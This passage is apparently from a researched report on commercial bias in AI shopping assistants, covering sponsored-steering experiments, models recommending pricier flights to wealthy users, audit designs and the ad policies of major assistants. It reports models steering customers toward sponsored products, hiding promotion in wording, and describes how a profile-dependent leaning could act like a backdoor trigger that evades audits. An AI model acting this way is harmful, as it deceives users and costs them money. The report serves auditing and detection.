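People who had been steered did not seem to regret it. After choosing, each participant could swap the book for $1, and 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. When the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Customer complaints are therefore unlikely to expose a leaning. (The participants were choosing a free book, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money.)

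The chatbots' wording showed signs of the promotion. They described sponsored books in 67 more words on average than other books, and in 29 more words when they had to hide the promotion. The tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. An auditor could check how a model describes each brand as well as which one it picks, although an honest adviser also tends to write more about the product it recommends.

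### Leanings that depend on the user

In the flight experiment, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of the customers with high-status jobs and 48.6% of the others. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of the high-status group. For the other group, Wu and colleagues report 27% in one place and 0% in another, but only 0% is consistent with the model's overall average of 37%.

Models can treat customers differently without any sponsor. In *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested 13 models as personal shopping agents in about 325,000 runs. The agents could look up facts about a fictional user or read the user's emails, and then recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Every user made the same kind of request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", so any difference in the recommendations had to come from the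 personal information.

Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. For flights between Denver and Chicago, the average price gap between wealthy and poor users was $198 for Claude Opus 4.8, $177 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and $92 for GPT-5.5. The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers blocked the financial information. According to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026), OpenAI responded that the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product.

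Priyanshu and colleagues accept that wealthy people may want a more comfortable flight. But comfort cannot justify recommending a more expensive flight when the user asks for the cheapest one. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, although the list included a $91 flight. The gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini's recommendations were clearly unwarranted, but there is no sign that anybody planted the behaviour, and no particular airline benefited. Failing a dominated-option test therefore doesn't prove that a bias was planted.

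Averaging over all users can hide most of this effect. The recommended flights cost $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for poor users than when requests included no personal information. In an equal mix of the two groups, the average price rises by only $17.

A brand leaning can disappear completely from an average in the same way. Suppose an assistant should recommend a vacuum cleaner brand in 20% of its answers, but does so in 25% of its answers to homeowners and 15% of its answers to tenants. If half the users are homeowners and half are tenants, the average is still 20%. A seller who wanted to reach rich customers and avoid attention might want this pattern.

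If the leaning affects only one user in ten and nothing offsets it, the overall share rises from 20% to 20.5%. Detecting that would take about 101,000 answers from each model, but about 1,090 would be enough if the auditor tested only the affected group. The auditor has to guess which group that is, so the user's profile works much like a backdoor's trigger, but there are far fewer plausible customer groups than possible trigger strings. Testing ten groups separately, with a stricter standard to allow for the ten tests, would take about 18,500 answers in total from each model.

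Such an audit needs realistic profiles. When the agents had access only to the subject lines of a user's emails, none of the 13 models showed a significant gap. An auditor who tests only from an empty account could miss a leaning that depends on information about the user.

### Instructions and weights

In the flight and eBook experiments, the favouritism came from written instructions. Anyone who runs the model can read its system prompt, and a sentence asking it to favour three airlines is direct evidence that somebody intended the favouritism. A leaning in the weights is spread over billions of numbers, and nobody can read it directly. Wu and colleagues tested only prompts and left training and other methods for later work.

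Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence in a way that makes the practical difference clear:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

In this formula, x is the product, u the user's preferences, c the conversation and π the commercial intervention. The first term is the probability that the model recommends the product with the intervention, and the second is the probability without it. If the intervention is a sentence in a prompt, the operator can measure both terms by asking the same questions with and without that sentence. If the intervention is in the weights, measuring the second term requires a version of the model without it, which an outside auditor usually lacks.

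An operator who suspects a leaning can start by running the model with an empty system prompt. If the leaning disappears, the prompt was probably the cause. If it remains, it may come from the weights, but the operator should also check the product catalogue and any search tool the model uses.

Reading a prompt does not replace testing the model, however. Even when Wu and colleagues added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. An inspector who had read only that instruction would have expected the opposite. Shoppers usually can't see the prompt, so they can't tell whether a model favours a brand because of its prompt or its training.

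A company that controls the prompt has little reason to train a leaning into the weights, unless it expects someone to inspect the prompt. Training makes more sense for someone who can tamper with the model but does not run the service, such as a contractor or a rogue employee.

### How the main assistants handle advertising

The main assistants' published policies don't allow what these experiments simulated. Qiu and Mei compared the policies as of May 2026:

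| Assistant | Stated policy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer for some users, with no influence on the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a sentence explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above or below the overview and, in some markets, inside it |
| Meta AI | Conversations may be used to personalise ads elsewhere; no disclosed paid placement in answers |
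| Perplexity | Product listings for which advertisers cannot pay |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

ChatGPT's advertising has grown quickly since it began in February 2026. By October, it reached 89 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI was also about to test picture ads, while its Plus and Pro subscriptions remained ad-free (gen-ai.news, *OpenAI is sticking more ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the ad rules between March and August.

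OpenAI says that the system that selects ads is separate from the one that writes the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that a specially trained language model reads the conversation and proposes ads. If this separation works as described, an advertiser can buy space under an answer about vacuum cleaners but cannot pay to appear in the answer itself.

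An outside auditor can test part of that promise by comparing ChatGPT's recommendations before and after a brand starts advertising, as in the example of the manufacturer's deal. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be quicker but less reliable, because the two may use different models.
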